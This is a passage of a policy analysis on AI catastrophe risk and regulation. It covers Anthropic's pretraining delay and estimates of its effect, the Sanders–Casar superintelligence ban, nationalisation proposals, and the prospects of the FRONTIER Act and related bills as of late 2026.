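Second, the company heads were worried about AI before they had AI companies to promote. Amodei debated the risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and later gave $10 million to safety research. In February 2015, ten months before starting OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

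These dates show that executives did not invent the danger to market their products, but not what the executives wanted as a result of their belief. In the same 2015 statement, Altman hoped regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because the first such machine would matter so much. A person who thinks that way has a sincere reason to found a company, raise billions and ask the government to obstruct rivals. OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, so an early, sincere fear does not reliably predict which rules a company will accept.

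The third reason is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". A company that calls its product lethal invites regulators to stop it, as Anthropic found in June. The capture story also fits poorly with Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes rules only for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. A company trying to shut out small competitors would be unlikely to exempt start-ups from its proposed rules.

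Even if a plot would be foolish, Amodei's plan has at least one useful side effect for Anthropic. Both essays say that slowing down at home must go together with keeping China behind. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, this means restricting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and stopping rivals from training their models on American ones without permission. Amodei probably wants this for the reasons he gives, since a slowdown that China ignored could leave China ahead. The restrictions would also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Sincerity and self-interest are both reasons to support export controls, so that support is poor evidence of which one drives the company, and support for a policy that required a sacrifice from Anthropic would be better evidence.

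### What the six-week delay was worth

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, from November to January. Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no particular incident had caused it and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work.

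Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might develop, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Their estimate appears in a response to the essay, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The six-week figure can also be right because it measures something different. Anthropic may lose much of its lead over OpenAI because of the delay, but it is still running smaller experiments and its competitors have not stopped. Amodei's claim about competition is therefore better supported than any claim that the delay bought the world much time.

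The delay is also hard to check. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a share filing carries legal risk. It adds that Anthropic released new models in September and November, so the delay hasn't yet affected anything on sale.

The 14-day wait annoyed people who share Amodei's fears. In the autumn the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's second essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's own 14-day waits would then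 add up to 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose would add up to between 12 and 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" he hoped for in his September essay.

The scale of Anthropic's actions fits a company that believes its warnings but is unwilling to fall far behind its rivals. It doesn't fit a pure stunt very well, because Anthropic gave something up, and it doesn't fit a company acting as though it had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while encouraging its rivals to race more safely.

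### The same scenario, very different policies

Sanders and Casar fear the same catastrophe as Amodei, but their bill would put his company out of business if it continued its current work. Scherer had feared that Sanders would end up debating on the industry's terms, but the industry did not propose the bill's new federal department or its prison sentences. Sanders's staff had used the forecast of mass job loss to justify policies he already favoured, but the only reason to ban superintelligence was the fear of losing control of AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, and one of them, Swante Scholz, thought an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely result of the current path.

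Nationalisation has supporters on the right as well as the left. In September 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for approval and fine them $1 million a day for deploying without it. The department would also recommend ways to manage or prevent superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, called this ominous and warned that the bill would set America back in the race with China.

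Public ownership is not neoliberal, but it could be neoconservative, depending on the government that took over. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a private company, but a government that owned the laboratory would not need its consent. A hawk might want that result, though Zeteo presumably doesn't.

Moratoriums on data centres are less closely connected to fears of catastrophe. Most opponents of data centres worry about electricity bills, water and land, and their campaign was growing without arguments about an AI takeover. But training a more powerful model takes more computing power, so people who fear a takeover also have a reason to support a moratorium.

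People who want a pause still support some of the hawks' tools. The Sanders bill would use export controls and international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence. Lifland wants an immediate pause followed by a serious attempt to negotiate with China, because he thinks safety will take many years, much longer than the American lead. If China refused any deal, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing, and try to slow China down in the meantime.

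### What could become law

None of these bills had passed by early December 2026, and most had little chance. The Los Angeles Times considered the Sanders bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up the pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "negative forces".

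Two narrower proposals, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill, were more realistic. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

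The other bill came from Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Semafor described it as the only bill with a viable chance before 2027. Cruz, a long-standing opponent of AI regulation, said it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". His description leaves out loss of control, the danger that alarmed Coxon and Amodei.

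Disagreements with Anthropic then put the agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by the financial news service Newsquawk. The dispute was over whether companies should only have to disclose risks or whether the Commerce Department should also have a continuing power to seek injunctions. Anthropic's own draft included court orders, so the company may not have been asking for less regulation. But Anthropic, which had publicly called for a law, had become one of the obstacles to the one most likely to pass.

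Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats who then take control will probably be more open to the FRONTIER Act than to overriding state laws. To enact any bill, they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
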